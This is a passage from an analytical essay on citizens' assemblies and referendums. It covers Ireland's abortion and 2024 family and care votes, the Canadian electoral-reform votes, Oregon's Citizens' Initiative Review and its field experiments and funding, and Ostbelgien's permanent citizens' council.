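The second statement has a further problem. A No voter who thought the Assembly was stacked would probably agree that only supporters of repeal were represented in it, and would lose a point for "knowledge". The score therefore measures what people thought of the Assembly as well as what they knew about it.

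The result for trust fits poorly with the idea that voters followed the panel's lead, because if they had, people who trusted the Assembly more should have been more likely to vote Yes. Perhaps voters learned from the Assembly's evidence without deferring to its members, but the three statements can't show that either, because they tested knowledge of the panel rather than of abortion law.

Suiter, who co-wrote the study, is more cautious in *Lessons from Ireland's recent referendums* (2018), where she calls the answer tentative. She reports that close to 90% of voters felt they fully understood the issues in the marriage and abortion referendums, compared with 47% in an earlier vote on children's rights (No voters only). The marriage and abortion referendums also had far bigger campaigns, which alone could explain the difference.

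Better evidence would come from interviewing the same voters before and after a panel reports, or from telling a random selection of voters about its conclusions, as experiments in Oregon have done. Neither method would show whether the Assembly got politicians to hold the referendum at all, which could have mattered enormously even if no voter had ever heard of the Assembly.

### What the members thought when they arrived

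Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2020), in *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide*, surveyed the Assembly's members at the start and end of each weekend. They needed the organisers' approval for every question and couldn't ask about abortion until the third of the five weekends, so nobody has a direct record of the members' opening views on abortion.

On the Saturday of that third weekend, 55 of the 89 members who returned the survey (62%) disagreed with leaving the constitutional position on abortion as it was, 25 took neither side and eight wanted to keep it. By the last Sunday, 75 of 87 (86%) wanted change, four took neither side and five wanted to keep it. The 86% is very close to the 87% who had just voted against retaining the article in full.

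A majority already favoured reform by the halfway point, and most of the later movement came from undecided members. Members without a university degree changed their views more than those with one. Among the 74 people who answered both the first and last of these surveys, the overall shift was statistically significant (*p* = 0.026). Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the data to tell whether the evidence persuaded the undecided members or whether they drifted towards the majority view.

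A national telephone survey of 1,029 adults in February and March 2017 asked how people would vote in a referendum to repeal the Eighth Amendment. Of all those surveyed, 38% were in favour, 23% were against and 39% gave no view. Farrell and colleagues report that 62% were in favour, the same share as among the Assembly's members, but their survey figure excludes people who gave no view, while the members' figure includes the undecided. Without the undecided members, support in the Assembly was 55 out of 63, or 87%.

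Some of that gap may come from the wording. Only the national question specified that repeal would remove the "right to life of an unborn child". The researchers also asked both groups, in identical words, whether the constitution in its current form should be changed, a more general question that they put to members from the first weekend. Agreement was almost equal, at 53% of members and 52% of the public. But only 5% of members disagreed, compared with 22% of the public, and a much larger share of members were undecided.

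The Assembly seems to have had too few opponents rather than too many supporters. Farrell and colleagues suspect that conservatives stayed away. Recruiters told people that abortion was on the agenda, the press was covering the campaign for repeal heavily, and anyone who had campaigned on the issue, or intended to, was ineligible. They suggest recruiting partly by opinion on the topic, as Climate Assembly UK did.

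### 23%, 60% and 64%

Plenty of other evidence shows that most voters already wanted some change before the Assembly began its work. In an *Irish Times* poll shortly before its first meeting, almost 75% of voters favoured repeal to allow abortion in limited circumstances, but it was less clear how much change they would support.

The Irish Times' *Opinion poll* reports that in May 2017, a few weeks after the Assembly voted, only 23% of 1,200 voters surveyed agreed that abortion should be legal in all circumstances, and 67% disagreed. It concludes that the findings "do not chime" with the Assembly's ballot. Commentators have often quoted the 23% as the share of the public ready for what the Assembly proposed.

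The comparison isn't fair. On the Citizens' Assembly's *Ballot 4B*, the 64% who would allow abortion without restriction as to reason include everyone who chose a limit of 12 weeks, a limit of 22 weeks or no limit. A voter who wanted abortion on request in the first 12 weeks and a ban afterwards would count towards that 64%, but could reasonably say no to "all circumstances". In the same newspaper poll, 73% preferred a 12-week limit when asked only about timing.

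In October 2017 the polling company Red C put the Assembly's ballot wording to 1,000 adults for Amnesty International, which was campaigning for reform. The Journal's *People were polled with the same questions as the Citizens' Assembly* reports that 60% supported abortion on request, either outright or up to some limit. That is within the margin of error of the Assembly's 64%. It is hard to believe that support rose from 23% to 60% between May and October. Opinion may have moved a little, but most of the difference must come from the question.

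The October poll also shows where the panel was clearly more permissive than the public. In the Assembly, 80% would have allowed abortion for a serious but non-fatal foetal abnormality, compared with 64% of those polled. For socio-economic reasons, the figures were 72% and 57%. The gaps were eight points or less on rape, fatal abnormality and abortion on request. Two months later, the parliamentary committee rejected the Assembly's advice on non-fatal abnormality and socio-economic reasons. This brought the plan closer to public opinion, though the committee's members may not have had the poll in mind.

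### Why 64% and 66% don't match

The Assembly and the referendum answered different questions. In the Assembly, 64% of members thought a future law should allow abortion without asking for a reason, while 66.4% of voters in the referendum agreed to let parliament make abortion law. After the referendum, many people still cited the two figures together as proof that the panel had represented the country's views. Involve's *The Citizens’ Assembly Behind The Irish Abortion Referendum* (2018) calls the two results strikingly similar.

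Many people could give different answers to the two questions without contradicting themselves. Somebody who wanted abortion to be legal only after rape, or only when the foetus could not survive, needed the constitution to change and so had reason to vote Yes in the referendum. In the Assembly, the same person would have voted against abortion on request. Many voters probably disliked part of the government's plan but still preferred it to the existing ban.

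The Assembly's first ballot was the closest match to the referendum question, and 87% voted against keeping the article in full. Public support for change was about 20 points lower. Both the panel and the public favoured change by clear majorities, but the near-identical percentages are a coincidence.

### 2024: two amendments, two heavy defeats

The next Irish panel to produce a referendum was the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality, which finished its work in 2021. It considered, among other subjects, the constitution's special protection for families founded on marriage and its 1937 article on the importance of women's "life within the home". In referendums on 8 March 2024, 67.7% voted against the family amendment and 73.9% against the care amendment, on a turnout of 44.4%, according to Democracy International.

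The care proposal received the highest No vote in any Irish referendum (McMorrow, 2024, *In Ireland, voters reject referendums on definition of family*). The previous record, 73.1%, was also against a panel's proposal, the 2015 plan to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates.

Voters in 2024 were judging the government's text, not the Assembly's. On care, the Assembly had wanted to replace the old article with a gender-neutral one that obliged the state to take reasonable steps to support care, both at home and in the wider community. The parliamentary committee kept the obligation, using the word "shall" and requiring the state to "take reasonable measures to support care within and outside the home and Family". The government's amendment said only that the state would "strive to support" care, and it covered only care among family members.

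Those changes matter legally because a court can ask whether a state that "shall" take reasonable measures has taken them, but it is much harder to prove that a government failed to strive. In *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland*, Glennon (2024) thinks the government chose the weaker phrase to avoid an enforceable duty. Confining the text to families also drew opposition. The Irish Times (2024) reported that Tom Clonan, an independent senator and disability campaigner, argued that it endorsed the view that disabled people must rely on relatives.

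### What explains the defeats?

Glennon, a legal scholar, admits that no referendum result has a single cause, but she points to several differences from the abortion vote. The gender-equality panel covered a whole field and made 45 recommendations. The government diluted its recommendation on care and did not explain in detail what would follow a Yes vote, whereas in 2018 voters could read an outline of the abortion law. It was also unclear what problem the new amendments would solve.

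CIVICUS, an alliance of civil-society groups, carried an analysis that instead blamed the timetable, because the government published its wording of the amendments in December 2023 and left only about six weeks to explain it. Verfassungsblog's *What The Irish No Vote to the Family and Care Referendums* (2024) emphasises legal effect, since the constitution had directly blocked same-sex marriage and abortion, but the 2024 amendments were abstract statements of values.

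Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024), commissioned by Ireland's independent electoral commission, provides some good evidence for testing these explanations. Interviewers questioned 3,557 voters outside 185 polling stations. The table gives No voters' main reasons.

| Reason for voting No | Family | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Wording vague or unsatisfactory | 27% | 12% |
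| Lack of clarity or information | 16% | 25% |
| No need for change | 17% | 16% |
| Distrust of government, or a protest | 7% | 6% |
| Protecting the role of mothers or women | 6% | 6% |
| Vagueness of "durable relationship" | 5% | – |
| The state's responsibility would shrink | – | 8% |
| Effect on carers and people needing care | – | 7% |
| Rights of people with disabilities | – | 5% |

Some caution is needed because No voters seem to have refused the interview more often than Yes voters. Only 57% of the sample said they had voted No on the family amendment, 11 points below the true figure, and the No voters who agreed to be interviewed may not be typical.

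The diluted care wording does not explain much of this. At most about 20% of No voters on care gave a reason that suggests they wanted a stronger duty on the state or better treatment of carers and disabled people. The dilution affected only the care amendment, but the family amendment also lost heavily. The two No votes differed by six points, while care would have needed 24 more points to pass.

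The dilution could still have hurt both amendments by discouraging the people who should have been campaigning for them. Gallagher's *Post referendum reflections* (2024) says that many Yes advocates "virtually held their noses" and called the wording better than nothing, while the passion was all on the No side. He also found a correlation of 0.96 between the Yes percentages for the two amendments, so the places that disliked one disliked the other, and mostly the same factors drove both results.

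The campaign was short, and in a follow-up poll for Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Care and Family Pre-Referendum Data Report 2024* (2024), just over half of voters said they had decided in the final week, and nearly a fifth on polling day. The share of adults who felt they understood the family amendment well was 42% in the last week of February and 38% in the final three days before the vote. According to The Irish Times' *Broadcasting moratorium should be scrapped for future referendums, commission says* (2024), the commission later asked for 16 weeks to prepare its information campaign for future referendums.

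But the 2018 campaign was short too. The government published its policy paper on abortion only 11 weeks before the vote, and it published the 2024 wording about three months before polling day. By March 2018, however, the public had been arguing for almost a year about a concrete plan, first from the Assembly and then from the committee. The 2024 wording was new in December 2023, and "durable relationships", the government's term for the unmarried families that would gain protection, had no agreed meaning.

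Uncertainty about what a Yes vote would do is therefore the best-supported explanation. It accounts for the two most common complaints in the survey, and lack of clarity was also among the main reasons given in a separate poll of 1,528 people, which Kenny (2024) describes in *Poll*. Among non-voters, 22% told the electoral commission's pollsters that they hadn't understood the questions. Glennon's explanation holds up best on this point, which overlaps with the argument about legal effect. No particular law depended on the result, so nobody could show voters the law that would follow.

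Distrust of the government probably contributed more to the No vote than the table suggests. Few people named it as their reason, but 66% of No voters on the family amendment thought the government had done a poor job, compared with 37% of Yes voters. Vague wording also loses more support when voters don't trust the people who will interpret it.

In the polling-station survey, 47% of voters knew that there had been a citizens' assembly on gender equality, though the true figure was probably lower because the sample had too few No voters. Yes voters were more likely to know than No voters, as in 2018, even though this amendment lost by a huge margin. Knowing about a panel may go with voting Yes mainly because both are common among people who follow politics and like reform.

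### A clear proposal that voters didn't want

The 2015 vote on the presidential age limit shows that voters can reject a panel's proposal even when it is clear. The proposal was very easy to understand. It would have lowered the minimum age for a candidate from 35 to 21. It came from the Convention on the Constitution, which had also recommended same-sex marriage, and both proposals went to the voters on the same day. Same-sex marriage won 62% of the vote, while the lower age limit won 27%.

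So many voters must have approved one of the Convention's proposals and rejected the other on the same day. If a panel's backing by itself strongly influenced voters, the two results should have been closer.

The panels' own votes give some indication of the referendum results. The Convention backed same-sex marriage by a far larger majority than the lower age limit, which it favored by only 50% to 47%. In a body of 100, that margin is too small to show real support.

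### British Columbia and Ontario

A lopsided vote in the panel doesn't guarantee that the referendum will pass, as two Canadian provinces found. British Columbia's 2004 assembly voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts with several seats. Ontario's assembly voted 94 to 8 to recommend a mixed system, in which people cast one vote for a local member and another for a party. Both proposals went to the voters without politicians rewriting them.

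To pass, a proposal needed 60% of the votes across the province and a majority in at least 60% of the electoral districts. In May 2005, British Columbia's proposal won 57.7% of the vote and a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, so it missed only the province-wide threshold. It would have become law under the Irish rule, which requires only a bare majority. Ontario's proposal won 36.9% in October 2007 and would have failed under either rule.

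In May 2009 British Columbia voted again on the same system, under the same thresholds, and support fell by nearly 19 points to 39.1%. The panel, its recommendation and its 146-to-7 vote had not changed, and both ballot papers named the assembly as the source of the proposal, so something else must explain the drop. The 2009 question asked voters to choose between the old system and the new one instead of saying yes or no to change. Both campaigns had public money this time, so the opponents were better organised, and four years had passed since the assembly was in the news.

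Farrell and colleagues, comparing Ireland with Canada, note that researchers found voters' knowledge mattered in the Canadian votes too. The difficulty with the Irish exit poll also applies here, because people interested in electoral reform are more likely both to have heard of an assembly on it and to want reform. Still, the comparison suggests a limit on how much a panel can help its proposal. Voters who know nothing about a panel can't take its advice, which they need most when the proposal is hard to explain.

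### What separates the successes from the failures

Together, these panels have led to nine referendum votes on eight proposals. The table shows each result and what happened to the panel's proposal before it reached the ballot.

| Vote | In favour | Passed? | What voters saw, compared with the panel's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, electoral system, 2005 | 57.7% | No (needed 60%) | Same |
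| Ontario, electoral system, 2007 | 36.9% | No (needed 60%) | Same |
| British Columbia, electoral system, 2009 | 39.1% | No (needed 60%) | Same |
| Ireland, same-sex marriage, 2015 | 62% | Yes | Government's wording, at least as strong |
| Ireland, presidential age, 2015 | 26.9% | No | Same in substance |
| Ireland, abortion, 2018 | 66.4% | Yes | Same approach, simpler clause |
| Ireland, blasphemy, 2018 | 65% | Yes | Offence removed, without the replacement most members preferred |
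| Ireland, family, 2024 | 32.3% | No | Government's term, "durable relationships" |
| Ireland, care, 2024 | 26.1% | No | Weaker duty, limited to families |

In the table, all three proposals that passed had been rewritten to some extent, and all four votes on a substantially unaltered proposal failed. So altering a panel's wording doesn't generally sink a referendum, despite the popular lesson from 2024 that it gets governments into trouble. The results don't show that rewriting helps, because three of the four failed votes on unaltered proposals were about electoral systems and faced a 60% threshold. On blasphemy, the government left out the replacement offence and still won comfortably, presumably because deleting an offence that hardly anybody defended was simple and popular.

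Politicians' changes to the text seem to matter mainly when they make the effect of a Yes vote harder to see or alienate the groups that would otherwise campaign for it, both of which happened with the care amendment.

Glennon suggests that a panel has most impact where the public already agrees on the need for change, the panel's work is thorough, politicians are properly connected to it, and voters can see what the change will mean in practice. The connection to politicians is a poor guide to the outcome. In both 2018 and 2024, the formal process went from an assembly to a special parliamentary committee and then to the government, but the results were very different.

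Existing public support is a better guide, but an opinion poll can easily overstate it. Democracy International recalls that most forecasts, including a newspaper poll a week beforehand, pointed to two Yes votes in 2024. People can like the general idea of recognising carers or unmarried families without feeling strongly about it, and such support is easy to lose once opponents ask what the proposed wording means. Most people had held an opinion on abortion for years, and the Yes share in the polls barely changed during 2018.

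Whether a change has a visible effect also helps predict the referendum result, up to a point. The marriage, abortion and blasphemy amendments each removed a specific legal obstacle, and all three passed. The amendment on the presidential age limit would also have removed one, but voters rejected it. A proposal seems to need both a purpose that most people already support and an effect they can picture.

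Nine votes from five panels are too few to test properly whether a panel's work affects how people vote in the referendum, particularly since Irish governments chose which recommendations to put on the ballot and when. None of the nine can be compared with a similar referendum held without a panel. The panels may have changed a good many votes at the margin, but there is no example of one clearly winning over a reluctant electorate.

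## What does Oregon's review panel do for voters?

The Irish panels worked before anyone had written a referendum question. An Oregon panel starts after petitioners have fixed the text of a ballot measure, and it can't change that text. Its members study the measure for four or five days and write a one-page Citizens' Statement, which the state prints in the official booklet it posts to voters, and the panel then has no further role. The first measure that a panel reviewed for the state, in 2010, became law although 21 of the panel's 24 members opposed it.

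Oregon's panel is called the Citizens' Initiative Review. It is much easier to study than the Irish model because the panel produces only a page of text. Researchers can randomly choose which voters see the page and compare the two groups, which was not possible with the Irish exit poll.

### From petition to pamphlet

A small state agency, the Citizens' Initiative Review Commission, chooses which measures the panel reviews. Under state law (*ORS 250.139*), it can pick only measures that citizens have put on a general election ballot by petition, so proposals from the legislature don't qualify. It must consider a measure's effect on public finances, whether the measure would amend the state constitution, and whether there is enough money for a review.

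The Commission then draws 18 to 24 registered voters by lot, with quotas. The law ranks the traits to match, starting with where people live, then party, voting history and age. The Commission may add others, such as gender and ethnicity. Members receive roughly the average daily wage plus expenses, including childcare, according to Puthenpurayil's *What is the Citizens Initiative Review Commission*. Puthenpurayil compiled that briefing during a fellowship with Healthy Democracy, the nonprofit that designed and ran the review.

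Each side of the campaign gets equal time unless a majority of the members decide otherwise. The chief petitioners name two people to speak for the measure and the Commission names two to speak against it. Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, in *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*, give the timetable for the two panels of August 2012:

- Monday: an introduction to the review and to the measure.
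- Tuesday: presentations and rebuttals from both sides.
- Wednesday: witnesses, whom the members pick from a list that Healthy Democracy has drawn up with the advocates, and discussion in small groups.
- Thursday: closing presentations, then a first draft of the findings.
- Friday: arguments for and against, a check of the whole Statement, and a press conference.

Organisers later cut the review to four days, including a weekend, and the panel to about 20 people. This saved money and made it easier for people with jobs to attend.

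The members vote on which claims go into the Statement and how to word them. According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission*, the law limits the findings, the case for the measure and the case against it to 250 words each. It also lets advocates on both sides comment on the draft arguments, and requires three quarters of the members to support any passage on the measure's cost.

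One of the 2012 panels reviewed Measure 82, which would have allowed private casinos. In its findings, the panel first reported that economists disagreed about the long-term effect on Oregon's economy, then warned that private casinos could take revenue from those run by Native American tribes. Below the findings, it presented a case against the measure, supported by 17 of the 24 members, and a minority's case in favour.

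Knobloch and colleagues checked both Statements from 2012 and found that the testimony, the documents or the measure itself supported every finding. They objected to one sentence in the case against casinos because it was ungrammatical and made little sense. At the end of the week, at least half the members of each panel recalled that they had arrived undecided. Almost all thought the moderators had been neutral.

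### A proposal from the man who later tested it

The review descends from the citizens' jury, a small panel that the civic reformer Ned Crosby developed in the 1970s. In 2000 the political communication scholar John Gastil proposed using such panels in elections. His first idea was to print a score beside each candidate's name showing how often the candidate's votes matched those of randomly selected panels. Gastil recalls in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* (2014) that Crosby moved the idea to ballot measures partly because it would appeal to state legislators, many of whom think that initiatives intrude on their job.

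The state of Washington rejected the proposal. Two recent graduates, Tyrone Reitman and Elliot Shuford, founded Healthy Democracy in Oregon and ran an unofficial trial in 2008. The legislature authorised an official trial for the 2010 election, then made the review permanent in 2011, by 36 votes to 22 in the House and 22 to 8 in the Senate. Former panel members hold six of the Commission's 11 seats, and former moderators hold two.

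Gastil also led much of the research on whether the review works. His team published its methods and data, and the experiments are well designed, but nearly all the evidence on Oregon comes from people who helped develop the idea or worked closely with those who did. Replication by a team with no connection to the review would be very valuable.

### Measure 73

Measure 73 became law against the panel's advice. It raised the minimum sentence for certain repeated sex crimes from 70–100 months to as much as 300 months, and set a 90-day minimum for repeated drunk driving. A telephone survey in September 2010 found 67% to 73% support for the measure (Gastil 2017, *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making*).

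The panel heard from victims of both crimes, first for the measure and then against it. As the week went on, the supporters' evidence looked weaker, and they threatened to walk out. The case against the measure, reproduced in the Citizens' Initiative Review's *CIR Statements 2010 2018* (2021), was that it would cost $238 million over ten years and that its definition of explicit material would cover sexting, an effect that even the measure's supporters had not fully considered.

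In the last weeks of the campaign, Gastil's team recruited 431 Oregonians online who had neither voted nor opened the official pamphlet. The team randomly assigned each person to one of four groups and then asked how they planned to vote.

| What the group read | For Measure 73 | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 31% |
| A bland letter from the Secretary of State about the pamphlet | 66% | 34% |
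| The official summary and the statement of costs | 66% | 34% |
| The Citizens' Statement | 40% | 60% |

Support was about 26 points lower among those who read the Statement. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 108 people, and the 95% margin of error on that gap is around 11 points. The true effect could therefore be anywhere from 16 to 37 points, but it is very unlikely to be zero. The third group matters most for the argument because its members also got official information about the measure, which made almost no difference to their votes.

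Many of the participants had answered the same question in August, before the panel met. Among those who supported the measure then, 71% still did after reading the Statement, compared with 88% in the other groups. Those who had been undecided shifted most. After reading the Statement, 78% of them opposed the measure, while 53% of those in the other groups supported it. The figures for undecided voters probably rest on only a few dozen readers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

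*Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, 2018) paired the experiment with a telephone survey of people, some of whom had come across the Statement in the ordinary way. Voters who said they had read it were much more likely to oppose the measure, and the association was about as strong as the effect in the experiment. But the authors describe some of the survey's results as mixed. Like the Irish exit poll, the survey can't establish cause on its own. Its main use is to check whether the experiment's result also appears outside the experiment.

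### What readers learn

Researchers used factual tests to find out whether voters understood a measure better, because a change in votes doesn't show this. One of the 2012 measures, Measure 85, proposed sending schools the corporate part of Oregon's "kicker", a refund that taxpayers receive when the state collects much more than it forecast. Gastil and his colleagues randomly assigned voters to four conditions and gave them all the same ten-item test about the measure. Knobloch and colleagues report that reading the Statement raised knowledge substantially.

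*Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled 13 of these experiments, conducted by 2018 in Oregon and four other states, with 10,872 respondents in total. The surveys asked whether particular claims about a measure were true or false and how sure people were. Each answer was scored from −2 (confident and wrong) to +2 (confident and right), with 0 for "don't know". This scale is sensible because a voter who is certain of something false is worse off than one who knows they don't know.

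Respondents who read a Statement gave a larger share of answers that were both right and confident than those who did not. The difference was about 10 percentage points among white respondents and about seven among Hispanic respondents. Black and Asian respondents also gained slightly less than white respondents. Sex, age, education and interest in politics made no detectable difference to how much people learned.

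Ársælsson and Gastil can't explain the ethnic gap by differences in prior knowledge or in faith in discussion, at least as the surveys measured them. They suggest that members of minorities may doubt that a panel of about 20 people in a mostly white state will include anyone like them. This is plausible, but the Statement doesn't list the panelists' ethnicity, and nobody has tested the idea directly.

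A gain of 10 points is real but modest, and the test was a favourable one. The true-or-false items came from claims in the Statements, and readers answered them in the same survey, just after reading the text, so they should do better than people who hadn't seen it. The experiments don't show how much voters remember when they fill in a ballot two weeks later. Also, in the pooled data some of the comparison group had read the official voter guide and some had read nothing, so the 10 points doesn't measure how much the Statement adds to the guide.

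Calling this knowledge also assumes that the panels are accurate, because a reader who picks up a claim from the Statement is better informed only if the claim is true. The check on the 2012 Statements is reassuring, but it covers only two of them.

### Following the argument or following the majority?

Voters use shortcuts because they have little time. Gastil describes experiments by the political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk, in which people chose between invented presidential candidates in a hurry and then reconsidered with all the information. About 70% stuck with their first choice, but with two candidates, tossing a coin would get half of the choices right. Ballot measures are harder still because they carry no party label.

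Voters could use a panel's verdict as another shortcut. Someone who sees that most of a panel of ordinary voters opposed Measure 73 after studying it for a week might vote no without reading further. Gastil at first hoped for this kind of signal, provided it came from people who had studied the measure. He now argues that readers also use what they learn to make up their own minds.

The Measure 73 experiment can't separate the effect of the majority's reasons from the effect of knowing which side the majority took, because every group that read the Statement saw both. A new experiment could easily test them separately by showing one group only the arguments and another only the vote count.

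Some of the results are hard to explain by imitation alone. Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues found that readers of the Statement learned facts and changed how they weighed the values at stake. Most of the measure's earlier supporters also kept supporting it despite the panel's opposition. But undecided voters moved so sharply towards the panel's side that some were probably taking its word. Most likely voters both learned from the Statement and deferred to the panel, but nobody knows in what proportion.

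A voter with ten minutes may reasonably rely on the panel, because the opinion of 24 people who spent a week on a measure may be the best evidence available. But that opinion is only as good as the panel. Even the 21 to 3 vote against Measure 73 partly reflects how well four advocates performed that week. The measure's supporters performed badly, and better speakers might have lost by less.

Motivated reading, the habit of accepting information that suits one's side and finding fault with the rest, does not seem to have been strong here, because a noticeable share of Measure 73's supporters gave up their position after reading the Statement. Strong motivated reading would have left supporters where they were and hardened opponents. Ársælsson and Gastil also cite earlier analyses of these surveys, in which Democrats and Republicans learned about equally from the Statements, and people who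 began with less accurate or more biased beliefs tended to gain more.

This is good evidence that party loyalty doesn't stop people from learning from a panel, at least on subjects such as tax refunds and sentencing rules. Ársælsson and Gastil acknowledge that most of the reviewed measures raised technical questions more than moral ones. Readers might well behave differently on abortion or immigration, where their identities are more tied to the answer.

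The evidence on voters' trust in the source is thinner than the evidence on their knowledge or votes. The earlier pooled analysis found that the Statement had more effect on people who trusted citizens' discussions in general. Its survey questions were about matters such as whether people from different parties can have civil discussions, which is a different question from whether this panel was fair. The surveys also treated trust as something readers already had, so they don't show that reading a Statement creates it.

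### How many voters read the page?

Researchers show people the Statement in an experiment, but in an election it competes for attention with the rest of the pamphlet and with the campaigns. Four fifths of Oregon voters say they use the pamphlet, according to Knobloch and colleagues, but they may not read the Statement. The slides in *The Citizens’ Initiative Review* give the results of three telephone surveys of people who had already filled in their ballots.

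| | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read at least one Statement | 29% | 43% | 44% |
| Knew of the review but read none | 11% | 9% | 10% |
| Didn't know of the review | 60% | 48% | 46% |
| Voters in the sample | 68 | 250 | 200 |
| Response rate | 9% | 4% | 3% |

The rise from 29% is uncertain because the 2010 figure has a margin of error of 11 points and the later two have margins of six or seven. The low response rates are a bigger problem. In 2014, only three of every 100 people the pollsters tried to reach took part. According to the slides, the samples resembled the electorate in demographics, party and voting, which rules out some kinds of bias. But the most important bias remains, because people who will talk to a stranger about a ballot measure are probably also more likely to read about ballot measures. Some respondents may also have claimed to read a page they only glanced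 at. The true figures are therefore likely to be lower, perhaps much lower.

Most readers found the page at least somewhat helpful, but fewer did in 2014 than in 2012. For the two measures of 2012, 65% and 73% called it very or somewhat helpful. In 2014, when panels reviewed measures on open primaries and on labelling genetically modified food, 56% and 58% did. The share who called it "very helpful" fell from around 30% to 14% and 13%.

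We can combine these numbers with the experiment to estimate roughly how much the Statement could change a result. Suppose Measure 73 would have won 67% of the vote without the Statement, 29% of voters read the Statement, and reading it lowered their support by 26 points, as in the experiment. Total support would then fall by 0.29 × 26, or about eight points, to 59%. The actual result was 57%.

The close match is partly luck, since the opposing campaign must also have changed some votes and the 29% figure is uncertain. Gastil declines to estimate the net effect. But the same arithmetic shows why the panel could not defeat the measure. To bring support down from 67% to 50%, about two thirds of all voters would have had to read the page and respond as the volunteers did. With a realistic readership, even an unusually persuasive Statement can decide only a fairly close vote.

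### Copies in other places

Healthy Democracy and its partners tried the review in Colorado, Arizona, Massachusetts and California between 2014 and 2018. Arizona's 2016 statewide review was the first to run on public money, which came from the state's Clean Elections Commission. Massachusetts legislators introduced a bill to make the review permanent and fund it from the state budget (Scholars Strategy Network, 2017), but it did not become law. Washington's legislature also considered a bill. As of *Can Voters Trust Each Other* (Gastil, 2022), no jurisdiction outside Oregon had written the review into law.

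In the pooled experiments, which include all four of these states, readers learned from the copied panels' Statements as well as from Oregon's. The samples for individual reviews were too small to show whether some groups of voters learned more in one state, or on one subject, than another.

The idea also spread to Korsholm in Finland and to Sion and Geneva in Switzerland, and *The Citizens' Initiative Review* lists trials on municipal issues in both countries for 2019. Small towns are promising places for a panel because a larger share of voters may hear about it or know a member. But none of the 13 pooled experiments comes from Europe. Swiss voters go to the polls several times a year and already receive an official booklet, so the American results are a poor guide to how much a panel's statement would help them.

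### A permanent institution without a budget

The 2011 law made the review permanent but gave it no money. The legislature set the Commission's first spending limit at one dollar, and the Commission had to ask for an increase in September 2012. The Oregon Legislative Fiscal Office's *2013-15 Budget Review* (2013) lists $115,000 in approved spending for the two years that included the 2012 panels, all of it from gifts and grants. That was about five cents for each of Oregon's little over two million registered voters. Even if Healthy Democracy had other costs that this figure leaves out, the review was very cheap by the standards of an election.

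Cost is therefore a weak objection to the review itself. The main difficulty was finding funders. The law bars the Commission from taking money from for-profit companies, unions and political action committees, the groups that fund American campaigns. The rule is sound because the Commission's value depends on its neutrality, but it excludes most of the people with a strong interest in ballot measures and money to spend on them. According to Puthenpurayil, well-funded groups that write initiatives have been unwelcoming anyway, because the Statement undercuts their advertising.

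The Commission had no permanent staff, so it relied on Healthy Democracy to raise the money and then hired the same organisation to run the panels. This was awkward, because the Commission's job was to ensure the panels were fair, and it could not have operated without the contractor it was supervising. There is no sign that this harmed the panels. The Fiscal Office nonetheless recommended in 2013 that Oregon stop running the Commission as a separate agency, and expected that the review's supporters would carry on the work.

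Panels reviewed measures for the state in 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016, and Healthy Democracy held a local review in Portland in 2018. Under Oregon law (*ORS 250.149*), the Commission must determine four months before each general election whether it has enough money. If it doesn't, it may not hold reviews or submit Statements for that election. The Oregon Legislative Fiscal Office's *Review of Semi-Independent Agency Reports (2024)* (2025) lists the Commission as nonoperational since the 2015–17 budget period for lack of funding.

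So there was no official review in 2024, even though there were measures to study. The *2024 General Election Measure Number Assignments* (2024) lists two citizens' initiatives. One of them, Measure 118, would have raised the minimum tax on large corporations and distributed the revenue to residents. Its effect on the state's finances made it the kind of measure the Commission must look for under the law.

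In 2026 Oregon's panel lacked the money for a review, and it also had no initiative to review. Petitioners had filed 88 potential initiatives, but by late June only one was still on track for the ballot (Maldonado 2026, *Nearly every proposed Oregon initiative won’t make it onto the November ballot*). That one, Initiative Petition 28, would have banned hunting, fishing and most ranching. In July the Oregon Secretary of State announced on the *Explanatory Statement Committees* page that the petition had too few valid signatures. The 2026 general election was the first since 1966 without a citizens' initiative (Nesbitt 2026, *Are we letting Oregon’s initiative process become a playground for political weirdness*).

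Nesbitt, who has sponsored an Oregon ballot measure, puts the average at ten initiatives per general election in the 1990s and 2000s, fewer than four in the 2010s and two so far in the 2020s. This decline weakens another common objection, that each panel can handle only one measure. Two panels could have covered only a fifth of the initiatives on a ballot with ten, but about half of those on a typical ballot in the 2010s. In 2024 they could have covered both initiatives, though not the measures that came from the legislature, such as that year's proposal to let voters rank candidates.

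The review is inactive, but the statutes still provide for the Commission, which a 2023 bill in the Oregon Legislature would have abolished. The Voters' Pamphlet manual, which the Oregon Secretary of State (2026) revised in January, also has a section on how the Commission should submit its Statements. To start again, the review would need an initiative on the ballot and money from either the legislature or a donor the law allows.

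## What does a permanent citizens' council add to a parliament?

In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking Community of Belgium, a permanent citizens' council picks most of the topics for regular citizens' assemblies and checks what politicians do with the results. Members of both bodies are chosen by lot. The parliament, which already had money, staff and the power to make laws, has paid for the assemblies since 2019 and has had to reply to their recommendations. Oregon, by contrast, made its review panel permanent by law but never funded it, and the reviews stopped.

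When the scheme began, Ostbelgien had only 77,185 people, in nine municipalities that Belgium acquired from Germany after the First World War. But it is one of the constituent parts of the Belgian federation, with its own government and a parliament that can legislate on subjects such as education and health. Most of the parliament's 25 members also have another job.

### A reform that the public hadn't asked for

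*Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2020) describes how the model came about. Niessen and Reuchamps both belonged to the expert group that designed it and have since helped to evaluate it, so much of the evidence again comes from people close to the project.

In 2017 the parliament asked 20 randomly selected residents for advice on childcare policy, and most of those involved thought it went well. Late that year Oliver Paasch, the head of the government, met David Van Reybrouck, whose book *Against Elections* argues for bringing random selection into politics. Van Reybrouck had helped found the G1000, which ran a large citizens' discussion for all of Belgium in 2011. The parliament invited the G1000 to form a group of experts. After consulting the leaders of all six parties, 14 of them spent three days in July 2018 working out a model.

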